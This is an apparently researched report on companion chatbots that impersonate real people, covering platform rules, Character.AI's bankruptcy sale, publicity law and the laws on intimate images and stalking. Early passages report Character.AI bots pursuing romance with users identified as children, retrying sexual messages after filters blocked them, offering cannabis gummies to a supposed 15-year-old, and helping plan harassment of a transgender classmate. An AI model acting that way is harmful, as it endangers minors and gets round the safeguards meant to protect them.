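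These numbers do not measure how often an ordinary child would encounter such material, because the researchers dropped the least responsive bots and sometimes raised sensitive subjects themselves. But registering the account to a child and clearly stating the child's age in the chat did not reliably stop adult characters from pursuing a romance. After Character.AI's filters blocked some sexual messages, several bots tried again or suggested waiting.

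About a dozen of the 50 listed bots imitated real people, including Olivia Rodrigo, Adam Driver, Joe Rogan and the American football player Patrick Mahomes. The 669 interactions are not broken down by type of bot, and the most detailed sexual examples involve invented characters, such as an art teacher. But a bot of the singer Chappell Roan told a supposed 14-year-old why a romantic relationship between them was acceptable. That bot is not on the published list of 50, so it is unclear how it came to be included in the test.

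The Mahomes bot offered cannabis gummies to an invented 15-year-old boy, and a bot of the internet personality Sam Hyde helped him plan to humiliate a transgender classmate. The researchers also found bots that very accurately copied the voices of Roan, Timothée Chalamet and Cynthia Erivo. They could not tell whether the celebrities had agreed to this. If they had not, the voices seem to conflict with Character.AI's rule on recordings.

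In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. ParentsTogether welcomed the change in *Character AI just became the first major AI chatbot platform*, calling Character.AI the first large service of its kind to limit chatting to adults. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing the company, told Fortune (2025) that the change was a "good first step", but that the company had not explained how it would verify ages.

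The earlier restrictions on public figures had applied only to minors, so adults were left with the general rule and its undefined exceptions.

### What passes to Character.AI's buyer

Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, under a procedure that allows a company to sell its assets under court supervision (anoni.net community, *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026). On 2 December, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the app, the brand and the AI models at auction with a bid of more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

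The winning bidder was only weeks old. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI identified the bidder's backer as the New York investment firm Octave Advisors after the judge made disclosure a condition. Disney separately won a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. Neither sale is final. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete both sales around the end of the month.

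Under the announced terms, adult users keep access to their accounts, characters and chat histories, all of which move to the new owner. The company denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer, because Smirks and Pangs will continue to run the service. Under-18 users' accounts and data will not transfer. The announcement makes no exception for characters that imitate real people, so most of them will presumably transfer too. The buyer has committed to safety and privacy standards only in general terms, so it is unclear whether it will keep the impersonation rule or enforce it any better.

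State attorneys general want firmer terms for the sale of Character.ai. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its users' data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found none of them in the draft contract that the company filed on 5 November, although the court could still add such terms when it approves the sale. Forty-two attorneys general later moved to block the sale. They count more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belong to minors. *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the data include chats, location information, IP addresses and "risk scores".

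The company can exclude minors only if it knows which users are minors. ParentsTogether Action found in August 2025 that Character.AI did not verify ages, so a child who registered as an adult could be included in the transfer unless a later check caught the account.

The dispute has centred on users, but their data can also include private information about other people. If a man pasted his former girlfriend's messages into a character's definition, the buyer would receive them as part of his account. If she had never used Character.AI, she would have no account to delete.

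### Fame instead of permission at JanitorAI

JanitorAI is a character marketplace popular for adult role-play. Its *Harassment* rule, last edited on 5 November 2026, bans depictions of real private individuals but allows depictions of public figures with "widely recognized celebrity status". Influencers, streamers, sex workers and similar online personalities do not count as celebrities, and users may not depict them "in any way".

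The rule covers text as well as pictures. A character counts as a depiction of a real person if it shares the person's name or if people explicitly associate it with them, even if it looks nothing like them. Meta's ban on intimate images and TikTok's 2025 AI rules had no equivalent provision. Changing the name slightly or adding a disclaimer does not exempt a character if the real person is still identifiable. On X, by contrast, the right label can keep a parody account online.

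JanitorAI's rule depends on whether the person is famous, whereas Character.AI's refers to permission. JanitorAI's celebrity exception does not distinguish a sexual chat from one about a star's films, so a film star who objects to a bot of herself would have to show that it broke another rule, such as the ban on degrading content about real people. A streamer apparently could not publish even a bot of herself, because the rule has no exception for consent. This makes moderation easier, since nobody has to check whether a claimed permission is genuine.

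JanitorAI does not explain why it protects adult performers and streamers more than film stars. The reason may be that online personalities are easier for a harasser to reach and have fewer lawyers. The distinction will be hard to apply. Of the real people whose bots ParentsTogether Action listed, Rodrigo and Driver are plainly celebrities, while PewDiePie and SSSniperwolf are YouTubers and therefore off limits. Rogan is best known as a podcast host, and it isn't clear which group he belongs to.

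Politicians get the strictest protection. JanitorAI's *Real Life Tragedies* policy bans depictions of living politicians and their families "in any context", which rules out satire as well as romance. It also bans bots of real crime victims, even as parody.

A separate rule against doxxing, the publication of someone's identifying details, prohibits sharing addresses, workplaces and private conversations without consent. It could cover a public bot built from a former partner's messages. Prosecutors have already pursued a man who used companion sites to harass a professor.

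### Narrower rules and fewer checks

Cantina is another service with AI characters. Its *Non-consensual Intimate Media Policy* treats creating or sharing sexual images of people without their consent as a severe violation of privacy. Like Meta's policy, it does not cover text.

Isekai Zero, a role-play service, holds creators responsible for how they design a character but not for the dialogue the AI generates, unless they deliberately designed the character to break the rules. This is fair to creators, who cannot fully control the model, but less helpful to the person portrayed. If someone publishes a friendly bot of a singer and the model makes it act as a user's lover, the creator is not responsible.

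Few of these services check for real people before a bot goes public. AI Dungeon, a text-adventure service, automatically checks scenarios, but does so to assign an age rating from "Everyone" to "Mature" or "Unrated". A romance with a named actor but no sexual content might receive a mild rating and go online. Creators who disagree with a rating can ask for a human review.

JanitorAI has more than 1.4 million public bots, too many for moderators to read closely. It screens images automatically and acknowledges that the system sometimes flags acceptable images and misses prohibited ones. For other content, it invites reports through a button on each bot's page or by email (*How To Report Content*). Moderators can remove a bot without warning, and their decisions are final under the *Content Guidelines Glossary*. Software that recognises real people in a persona's text could help moderators,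 but it would still have to distinguish a private person from an invented character with the same name.

The smallest sites have hardly anyone to moderate them. For *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism interviewed four developers whose platforms compete for users leaving Character.AI. One had built his site in three weeks and ran it alone. A Romanian couple personally read the messages their app flagged. Many of the sites the Bureau reviewed required at most a ticked box as proof of age.

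Minh Luong let users of OpenCharacter, a platform he built and has since sold, connect their own AI models, including ones without safety training. He told the Bureau that most of the chats were romantic or sexual role-play. Users of such a site can avoid the limits that providers such as OpenAI train into their models, and the site's own policy may be the only limit left.

### Pressure from payment companies and app stores

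Payment processors can force a site to adopt rules that its users would not choose. A site that is dropped by its processor loses subscriptions and purchases from all its customers, including those who never used the disputed content. The clearest example is Civitai, which hosts image-generation models rather than chatbots.

In May 2025 Civitai announced that it would lose card payments from the 23rd. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that users would then be unable to start memberships or buy the site's currency. On 22 May the company banned models and images of real people. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) described the change as a requirement, to be completed that week, for continuing talks with specialist payment partners. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the company also cited new regulations in the United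 States and Europe.

The ban applied to celebrities and private people alike, "regardless of context or rating", so it covered a respectable portrait of a musician as well as pornography. Moderators can apply such a broad rule faster than one that requires them to judge each picture, and speed mattered to a company about to lose its card payments. Civitai later launched a version of the site with ordinary card payments through the processor Stripe. Civitai said this was possible because its moderation system had reassured the partners responsible for compliance.

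Companion sites that depend on subscriptions are vulnerable to payment processors in the same way as Civitai. Seewa AI, one of the small sites in the Bureau's investigation, charges $12.49 or $24.99 a month. But Civitai's crisis concerned pictures, and a processor may worry less about sexual text written in an actor's name, because it is harder to spot and less likely to cause a scandal.

App stores have similar power over mobile apps because they can refuse to distribute them. Storychat, a service for AI characters and stories, tells users that it complies with Apple's and Google's content rules and with payment processors' requirements. A service can avoid the stores' rules by operating only as a website, but it still needs a way to take payments. Stores can also impose an adult age rating, as ParentsTogether Action wanted for Character.AI, though that would not help the person portrayed.

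### Why removal after a complaint falls short

Character.AI told Futurism in December 2024 that it takes "swift action to remove reported Characters" that break copyright law or its policies. It had just deleted bots based on characters owned by Warner Bros. Discovery, including some from *Harry Potter*. Private people usually find bots of themselves only by chance, while a film studio can employ staff to search for its characters.

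According to Futurism's *An AI Company Published a Chatbot Based on a Murdered Woman*, the father of Jennifer Crecente, whose former boyfriend murdered her in 2006, discovered a Character.AI bot based on her in 2024 through a Google Alert on her name. Her uncle, a well-known games journalist, complained on X, and Character.AI replied that it would delete the bot for violating its policies. The same rule protects living private individuals, but most of them have no alert on their name and no large following. A bot that used only a first name or nickname would be even harder to find.

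Some copies of a bot may also remain after a complaint. In March 2025 Megan Garcia, who was suing Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, found that the site hosted bots of him. Fortune (2025) reported that three bots with his name and picture were no longer available, but a fourth, called "Sewell", was still online. Futurism quotes his mother's lawyers as saying that the bots imitated his personality and offered calls in his cloned voice. Character.AI deleted the characters after Futurism sent it links.

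Users cannot report private bots that other people create. On Storychat, for instance, only the creator can see a character set to private.

Operators may still be able to read private chats. Seewa AI's developer, Noé Campo, told the Bureau that he could read every conversation on his site, even though the site promised users that their chats stayed private. Luong had also read many of OpenCharacter's chat logs. Operators could therefore search private bots for imitations of real people, but routine searches would expose the intimate conversations of all users, including the majority who have not imitated a real person.

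Removed material can also reappear elsewhere. Civitai gave uploaders a short period to retrieve their models before deletion, and users organised to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI tools. Persona bots are even easier to move than image models, which are large files that someone has to download before they are deleted. A celebrity's persona may be only a few sentences that its creator can retype on another site.

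## Does the right of publicity cover a chatbot's imitation?

A singer who gets a bot of herself taken down on one site may find it on another the next day. A court could order the people behind it to stop and to pay her. In the United States, her most direct claim would rest on the *right of publicity*, a person's right under state law to control the commercial use of their identity. *Courts and Legislators Address the Right of Publicity* (Chauvet and Jarquin, 2024) reports no federal equivalent, and *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* (Schneider) reports that more than 30 states have a statute. California and New York, where much of the entertainment industry works, have produced many of the leading cases.

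### What the person portrayed has to prove

California has two versions of the right. The statutory version, section 3344 of the Civil Code, was enacted in 1971 and makes a person liable for knowingly using someone else's "name, voice, signature, photograph, or likeness" without prior consent. The use must be on or in a product, or must help to advertise or sell something, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3344*. A successful claimant receives $750 or her actual losses, whichever is greater, and can also recover profits from the use, according to a California Assembly bill analysis. The $750 minimum gives people who aren't famous a reason to sue, but the loser pays the winner's legal fees, which makes a doubtful case risky.

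Judges developed the other version, the common-law right. The complaint in *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists the four elements of a claim: the defendant used the claimant's identity, gained an advantage by appropriating her name or likeness, lacked her consent, and injured her. The advantage need not be money, since a California appeal court wrote in *Ross v. Roberts* (2013), as quoted by the legal research service Alexi, that it may be gained "commercially or otherwise".

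New York relies on two old sections of its Civil Rights Law. Section 50 makes it a misdemeanour to use a living person's name, voice, picture or portrait in advertising or "for the purposes of trade" without that person's written consent. Section 51 lets the person sue for damages and an injunction. New York's courts recognise no wider common-law right, and they interpret "trade" narrowly to leave room for news, fiction and satire.

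Lindsay Lohan and Karen Gravano sued over characters in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* that they said imitated them. In 2016 a New York appeal court rejected their claims, partly because the game's story and the player's choices made it a work of fiction and satire. The state's highest court upheld the result in 2018 because it found neither woman recognisable in the game, though it accepted that a computer-generated avatar can be a "portrait".

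None of these claims requires proof that anyone was fooled, so a label such as "unofficial AI parody" is no defence by itself, though it can protect an account under a platform's impersonation rules. A bot with a singer's name on its page plainly uses her name, but the usual obstacle is showing that someone is using it to sell something.

### Imitation without a name or a picture

If a creator deletes the singer's name but leaves her tour dates, catchphrases and the plots of her best-known songs, section 3344 gives the singer little help, because a federal appeals court has interpreted its terms literally. The common-law right extends further, as two advertising cases show.

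In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), Bette Midler had refused to sing in a car commercial, so Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. The commercial did not use Midler's name or picture. The court held that section 3344 did not apply, because "voice" meant her actual voice and "likeness" meant a visual image. But it held that she still had a common-law claim, because the advertisers had deliberately imitated a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product.

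*White v. Samsung* (1992) went beyond voices. Samsung's advertisement showed a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside the letter board from *Wheel of Fortune*, the game show Vanna White co-hosted. The same appeal court agreed that the robot was not White's "likeness" under the statute, but it allowed her common-law claim because the details together made clear whom the advertisement depicted.

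*Carson v. Here's Johnny Portable Toilets* (1983) is closer still to a text bot because it concerned words. A court applying Michigan law found that a toilet company had appropriated Johnny Carson's identity by using "Here's Johnny," the phrase that introduced him on television. If those two words were enough to identify Carson, a few thousand words describing a singer's biography and mannerisms can probably identify the singer.

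These precedents have limits. All three companies used a celebrity to sell an unrelated product, whereas a persona bot is itself the product. Judge Alex Kozinski objected to the *White* decision, arguing that a right over anything that brings a celebrity to mind would leave too little room for parody and new work. The cases also help famous people most. Only a few friends may recognize a former partner's texting style, so it has no obvious commercial value.

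### Suits over chatbots that mainly use text

The closest decided case is from China. The defendant ran a bookkeeping app that let users create "AI companions", and many users based theirs on the same public figure, according to LexBlog. The app recommended the virtual version of him to other users and let people train it to interact in a lifelike way. The Beijing Internet Court found that the defendant had infringed his rights in his name and image. American Legal Blogger's *Beijing Internet Court Published Model AI Related Cases Part II* (2026) reports that the interactions also infringed his general personality rights, which protect more than commercial value.

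The company argued in effect that its users had supplied the material. But the court found that the app's design and algorithms "encouraged and organized" the uploads, so it treated the company as a content provider (Yu, 2022, *SPC Releases Typical Cases on Protection of Personality Rights*). China's Supreme People's Court included the ruling in a set of typical cases in April 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared.

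In the United States, the motivational speaker Tony Robbins sued the makers of YesChat in June 2025. *Tony Robbins vs YesChat.AI* (Gauci, 2025) reports that his companies counted at least eleven bots on the site with names such as "Talk to Tony Robbins". YesChat's subscriptions cost $8 to $40 a month, while Robbins sold access to his own licensed chatbot for $99. *Tony Robbins Sues Over Unauthorized AI Chatbots* (Maddaus, 2025) reports that his lawyer, Brian Wolf, knew of no earlier suit by a public figure over a chatbot replica. The complaint combines California's right of publicity with trademark and false-advertising claims and seeks at least $10 million.

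Robbins can point to a competing product and lost sales, but an actress who has never offered a companion bot, and never would, cannot show that kind of loss. Her injury is that strangers are paying for simulated intimacy with her without her consent.

The journalist Julia Angwin's complaint against Superhuman, which owns the writing assistant Grammarly, concerns only text. Subscribers paying $12 a month could get comments on their drafts under the names of Angwin, Stephen King and hundreds of others. The screen showed "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" above advice such as "Sharpen the opening". Angwin had not written the advice and learned of the feature from another journalist's article. Superhuman disabled it on the day she sued, according to Schneider.

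Grammarly's experts did not hold conversations, so this is not quite a persona-bot case. But Angwin's argument does not depend on a cloned voice or face, because Superhuman itself chose the names and displayed them in a paid product. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Whose Voice Is It Anyway* (2026) identifies the issue as what happens when a person's identity "becomes part of what is being sold". This would also describe a subscription app that lists a singer among its girlfriend chatbots.

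Neither American suit involves romance, and neither appears to have led to a ruling on publicity rights. No American court is known to have ruled on a text chatbot that flirts while imitating a living person.

### The free-speech defence

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects novels, films and songs about real people, even when they are sold. Courts must therefore separate creative work about a celebrity from merchandise that merely reproduces the celebrity's likeness. The California Supreme Court set out its *transformative-use test* in *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001), a case about an artist who sold T-shirts printed with his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges. The case involved a statute on dead celebrities modelled on section 3344, but courts apply the same test to living ones.

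The court first compares what the defendant copied with what he added. The work is transformative, and the defence succeeds, if the celebrity's likeness is one of the raw materials for something new, but not if the likeness is the "very sum and substance" of the work. Artistic quality does not matter. Saderup drew well but lost because he had put his skill into a conventional portrait.

In a close case, the court also considers where the work's market value comes from. If most of it comes from something other than the celebrity's fame, such as the artist's own reputation, the work generally doesn't violate the right of publicity. If most of it comes from the fame, the work may still be transformative, but the defendant has to show that from the work's content.

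Later courts have both accepted and rejected the transformative-use defence. In *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003), a comic book turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into the villainous Autumn brothers, half human and half worm. The California Supreme Court found this plainly transformative. In *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011), the rock band No Doubt had agreed to appear in the game *Band Hero*, but players could make the band's avatars perform other artists' songs and make the singer Gwen Stefani's avatar sing in a man's voice. A state appeal court rejected the defence because the avatars were exact copies of the musicians doing what had made them famous.

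In *Keller v. Electronic Arts* (2013), a college football video game copied real players' shirt numbers, builds and home states but left out their names. The company argued that the game was transformative because users could edit the players. Two of the three federal appeals judges disagreed, because the game still put realistic versions of the athletes on a football field. The dissenting judge, Sidney Thomas, gave more weight to the game's creative work as a whole and to users' contributions.

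A singer suing over a persona bot would rely on *No Doubt*. People open the bot to talk to an imitation of her, and the closer the imitation, the better it sells. The model's new sentences do not change this, just as new songs did not help Activision defend its avatars. Horwitz reports in *Taken* that Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, took a similar view of Meta's celebrity bots. Lemley told Reuters that California excuses uses that create something entirely new, but "that doesn't seem to be true here".

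The bot's creator would answer that the singer is famous for singing, not for private texts with strangers. The romance, the dialogue and the other characters are all invented. A printed novel with the same plot would be hard to stop, and there is no good reason to protect the story less because readers can reply. The creator could cite Olivia de Havilland's failed suit over the television series *Feud*, in which a California court held in 2018 that the makers did not need her permission to portray her. The creator could also cite *Ross v. Roberts*, in which a rapper had taken the name and some of the life story of a notorious drug dealer. The court found that the rapper's invented tales of crime made his music transformative.

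The outcome will probably depend on how much the bot changes the persona. The bot titled "CEO Jungkook and you're his assistant" gives a pop star a different job and a plot, so its creator has a plausible defence. The defence is much weaker for a bot that faithfully imitates the same star, with his real age, job and tour. But even the CEO bot uses his real name to attract users, and both bots resemble him far more closely than the half-worm Autumn brothers resemble the real people they were based on.

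The few rulings on generative AI are preliminary. In *Young v. NeoCortext* (2023), a reality-television contestant sued over Reface, an app that lets users swap their faces with celebrities' in pictures and videos. The company asked the court to dismiss the case early, arguing in part that its use was transformative. Knowing Machines' *Young v. NeoCortext* records that the judge refused and also held that federal copyright law did not displace the claim. The ruling let the case proceed but did not decide whether the company would eventually win.

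### Whether a chatbot's replies are speech

The transformative-use test assumes there is a speaker, because a defendant has to show that the work has become primarily his own expression. A comic-book writer chose every line the Autumn brothers speak, but no one chooses the words when a bot invites a user to its tour bus.

In a different kind of case, Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its bots' output. On 21 May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss the suit against the company, its founders and Google, according to Tech Policy Press' *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025). She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. In her view, the companies had compared chatbots with films and video games without explaining why words assembled by a language model should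 count as expression.

Conway left open, for later in the case, whether chatbot output is speech, and she allowed Character.AI to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning. It does not bind judges elsewhere.

The answer may differ between a bot's persona and its replies. A human author writes the description and greeting, and the First Amendment protects them as it protects other fiction. But if the replies do not count as anyone's expression, a company has less creative work to point to in the comparison. The opposite view is that people have a right to read and take part in fiction however it is produced, and that developers make expressive choices when they train a model.

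### Cloned voices and digital-replica laws

The law is clearer on imitations of voice and appearance. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage recorded scripts for clients they met on the freelance site Fiverr. The clients turned out to be employees of Lovo, an AI voice company, which the actors say sold clones of their voices under invented names. In July 2025, Judge Oetken decided in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) which of their claims could proceed.

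Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025) reports that the actors' claims under New York's publicity law and for breach of contract survived, but their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims did not. Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) explains that copyright protects a particular recording, not the abstract qualities of the voice in it. The publicity ruling could matter more to performers because it lets them bring claims over AI clones under a statute that dates from the age of printed portraits, even when the clone has someone else's name. The actors still have to prove their allegations.

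Lawmakers have also written statutes specifically for *digital replicas*, which are computer-made imitations of a real person's voice or appearance. The definitions vary, but they largely leave out text.

| Law | What it covers | Does it cover a text-only bot? |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024 | Use of a name in advertising or selling; unauthorised use of a voice, real or simulated, or an image; tools made mainly to produce them | Only if someone uses the person's name to advertise or sell |
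| New York's replica laws | Realistic imitations of dead performers; contracts for replicas of living ones | No |
| California's 2024 replica laws | Highly realistic imitations of voice or visual likeness, for dead celebrities and in living performers' contracts | No |
| Federal NO FAKES bill, 2026 | Unauthorised digital replicas of anyone's voice or visual likeness | No |

California's AB 1836 shows how the exclusion works. Under the bill, a digital replica represents someone in a recording, image or broadcast where the person "did not actually perform or appear", or where someone has fundamentally altered the person's performance. A typed message contains no performance or appearance, so it falls outside the definition. The Assembly analysis describes another proposal with looser wording, which referred to a digital simulation of a person's "voice or likeness". A lawyer might have argued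 that "likeness" covers a personality in text, but after *Midler* that argument would probably have failed in California.

There are good reasons for these laws to leave out text. A realistic recording can make people believe an event really happened, while written imitation is an old literary form. A law against identifiable imitation in prose could catch satirical columns, biographical novels and most real-person fiction. But leaving text out means a bot can carry on a month-long sexual relationship in a singer's name without producing anything the laws define as a replica.

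The NO FAKES bill, formally the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act, would create the first federal right of this kind. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to McDermott's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). Platforms would have to remove unlicensed replicas, and Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) puts their potential liability at up to $750,000 per work. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reports that some senators raised First Amendment concerns but expected to resolve them before a full vote. The bill was awaiting that vote in mid-July, according to Siler's *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026).

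The NO FAKES Act would protect "voice and visual likeness", according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026), so it would do little for someone whom a chatbot imitates only in text.

### Who would be liable

The chatbot's user is the hardest person to sue. A fan who flirts with an imitation of a singer at home isn't advertising or selling anything, so section 3344 and New York's law don't cover it. The common-law phrase "commercially or otherwise" might cover private enjoyment, but the singer would still need to prove an injury from a conversation that nobody else has read.

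A bot creator who publishes the persona is more exposed to liability, especially if the app pays creators per message or the bot promotes the creator's other work. But many creators earn nothing, and a judge might not consider a high interaction count an advantage. Creators may also be anonymous teenagers with no money. For these reasons, a claimant will usually prefer to sue the host platform.

Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, protects host platforms by preventing courts from treating them as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This protection does not apply to intellectual-property law, and courts disagree about whether the right of publicity counts as intellectual property.

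The federal appeal court for California and other western states held in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007) that the exception covers only federal intellectual property, so the shield can block a state publicity claim. The appeal court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), a case brought by a newsreader whose photograph appeared in a dating advertisement. A singer may therefore have a better chance against a platform in Philadelphia than in Los Angeles. The NO FAKES bill would largely avoid this dispute for voices and faces, because its new right would be federal intellectual property.

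Even in California, the shield covers only content that someone else provided. YouTube invoked it when Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak sued over videos that used his likeness to promote a Bitcoin scam. In 2024 an appeal court in San Jose ruled that the law did not fully protect the company (*Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak wins latest round in lawsuit vs YouTube*, The Star, 2024). The court let Wozniak pursue his argument that YouTube had contributed its own content, such as the verification badges on hijacked channels.

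A claimant can make that argument more strongly about a persona bot, because the creator provided the name and greeting but the host's model writes the replies. A company that both hosts the bot and provides the model, as Character.AI does, will struggle to show that the replies came from someone else. An app that rents its model could say that the provider wrote them, which might protect the app but would leave the provider exposed to liability.

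A model provider has other defences. It sells a general tool, may not know that the singer's bot exists, and does not use her name to attract customers. Tennessee's rule on tools would not normally apply, because imitating particular people is not the main purpose of a general model. Its defences are weaker if it advertises the ability to talk to celebrities or ignores repeated complaints. Claimants have started to test the limits of providers' responsibility. The ABA Journal describes a class action filed in January 2026 against xAI over sexualised images that its chatbot Grok allegedly made from women's photographs.

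### One singer, three bots

Suppose Ilse Corvane, the invented singer in the earlier sample prompt, is a real star who lives in California. A fan pastes the prompt into a general-purpose assistant, exchanges flirtatious messages with it every evening, and shows them to nobody. Corvane has almost no publicity claim against him, because he is not using her name commercially. Her claim against the model provider is not much stronger. She could argue that the ability to play any star is part of what subscribers pay for, but the provider did not offer her in particular, and the fan supplied the name.

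Now another user publishes the same persona on a companion app as "Ilse Corvane, your secret girlfriend". It is still text only, but visitors must pay $10 a month to continue after the greeting. Because her name is now on a paid product, the case is close to Robbins's and Angwin's. The persona keeps her real age, job and tour, so the transformative-use defence looks weak. The app's operator will argue that Section 230 shields it from liability for the creator's title and description. That argument fails for anything the operator wrote itself, such as an advertisement with her name in it, and is doubtful for the replies if the operator runs its own model. Corvane has a serious case, although no American court has yet decided one like it. If the creator renamed the bot "Elsa Corvain" and changed nothing else, she could still use the common-law right.

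In the last version, the app adds her cloned voice and a moving image of her face. *Lovo* supports a claim over the voice under New York law. Tennessee's statute could apply if the app makes the clone available there and knows she has not agreed, and the NO FAKES bill would give her a federal right to have it removed. The free-speech defence is even weaker here, because the *No Doubt* court refused to treat this kind of exact copy as transformative. If the images are sexual, she may also have a claim under intimate-image laws, which do not depend on whether anyone made money. But if the first fan adds the same voice and face to his bot and shares it with nobody, her publicity claim against him still lacks a commercial use.

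## What other laws protect the person portrayed?

A publicity claim is of little use to a schoolteacher or former partner whose name has no commercial value. They have to rely on laws about sexual images, stalking, reputation and personal data. Most of these laws treat private people and celebrities the same, but many apply only if there is a picture, an audience or an intent to harm.

### Intimate images and the 48-hour rule

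The main federal law in the United States is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, signed on 19 May 2025. It criminalizes publishing certain sexual images of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove such images on request.

The offence covers authentic images and "digital forgeries", which are realistic images made or altered by computer. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published it online without her consent, and that he intended to cause, or did cause, her psychological, financial or reputational harm. The image must not be a matter of public concern, and she must not have voluntarily exposed what it depicts "in a public or commercial setting". The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person depicted is a minor. Threatening to publish such an image can also be a crime.

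Under the condition about commercial settings, a man who publishes a fake sex video of an adult performer might argue that she has already shown her body for money. She could reply that the scene never took place, so she never exposed what the video shows. Her reading seems better, but the wording leaves room for his argument.

The removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026. The person depicted, or someone she has authorised, sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image and states that she did not consent to its publication. The platform has 48 hours from receiving the request to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The FTC (2026), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces this duty and runs a website for complaints. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify'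 websites* (2026).

Before the deadline, the FTC sent reminders to 15 large companies, including Meta, Discord and X. None was a specialist companion app. It then warned 12 companies whose tools digitally undress people in photographs. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) also reports that federal prosecutors in New York announced two arrests under the Act.

A character marketplace probably has to comply as well, because the Act covers services that mainly provide a forum for user-generated content. The duty less clearly covers an app that offers a single companion and generates the pictures with its own model. The duty also applies only to images "published on" the platform, which may not include a picture that a bot generates for one user in a private chat.

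### Why sexual text falls outside

The Act uses the definition of an intimate image from a 2022 law, *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*. Broadly, the image must show a person's uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple, or show the person in specified sexual situations. That law uses the definition of "visual depiction" from the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, which includes film, videotape and data that can be converted into a visual image.

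A written message doesn't meet these definitions, however explicit it is, because it doesn't show anyone's body. A forgery must also be indistinguishable from an authentic image to a reasonable person. If a persona includes instructions for generating nude pictures, there is no picture to judge by that test until someone generates one, though a lawyer might argue that the persona is data that can be converted into an image.

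Neither the offence nor the removal duty therefore covers sexual messages in a real woman's name or sexual audio in her cloned voice. Some pictures are also excluded. The lingerie images Reuters obtained from Meta's celebrity bots, for example, would probably not be covered unless they also showed a sexual act.

### The stalled DEFIANCE Act

The Take It Down Act does not expressly let victims sue, according to *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* from NAAG, the association of state attorneys general. The 2022 law lets them sue, and a victim who wins can recover her actual losses or $150,000, plus legal costs. But NAAG considers it unsettled whether that law covers forgeries as well as authentic images.

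The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* would let victims sue people who make, share or solicit sexual forgeries. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the forgery is connected to stalking, harassment or sexual assault. Labelling the image as fake would not be a defence.

The bill would also cover some images that nobody shares. Suppose a man has a bot generate a realistic nude of his colleague and keeps it to himself. She could sue if he knew, or recklessly ignored, that she had not consented and that making it was reasonably likely to harm her. She would have to find out about the image first. The bill would give her no claim over text.

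The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on 13 January 2026, but it had stalled in the House by 17 November, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, published by a campaign group, warns that supporters will have to start again if the House does not vote before it adjourns in December.

### Stalking, harassment and the professor's case

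Stalking law can apply even when no image is involved. Under the federal statute, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to harass, intimidate, injure or kill someone, or to watch the victim for such a purpose. They must also prove that the defendant used the internet or another listed means for a course of conduct of at least two acts. That conduct must have put the victim in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or have caused or been reasonably likely to cause substantial emotional distress.

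Federal prosecutors in Massachusetts used this law against James Florence, an IT worker. One of his victims was a university professor who had been his friend. He created at least three chatbots of her on two platforms between about September 2023 and July 2024, according to court records quoted in 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform*. He gave them her date of birth, home address, job, hobbies and usual clothes, as well as her husband's name and the date of her mother's death.

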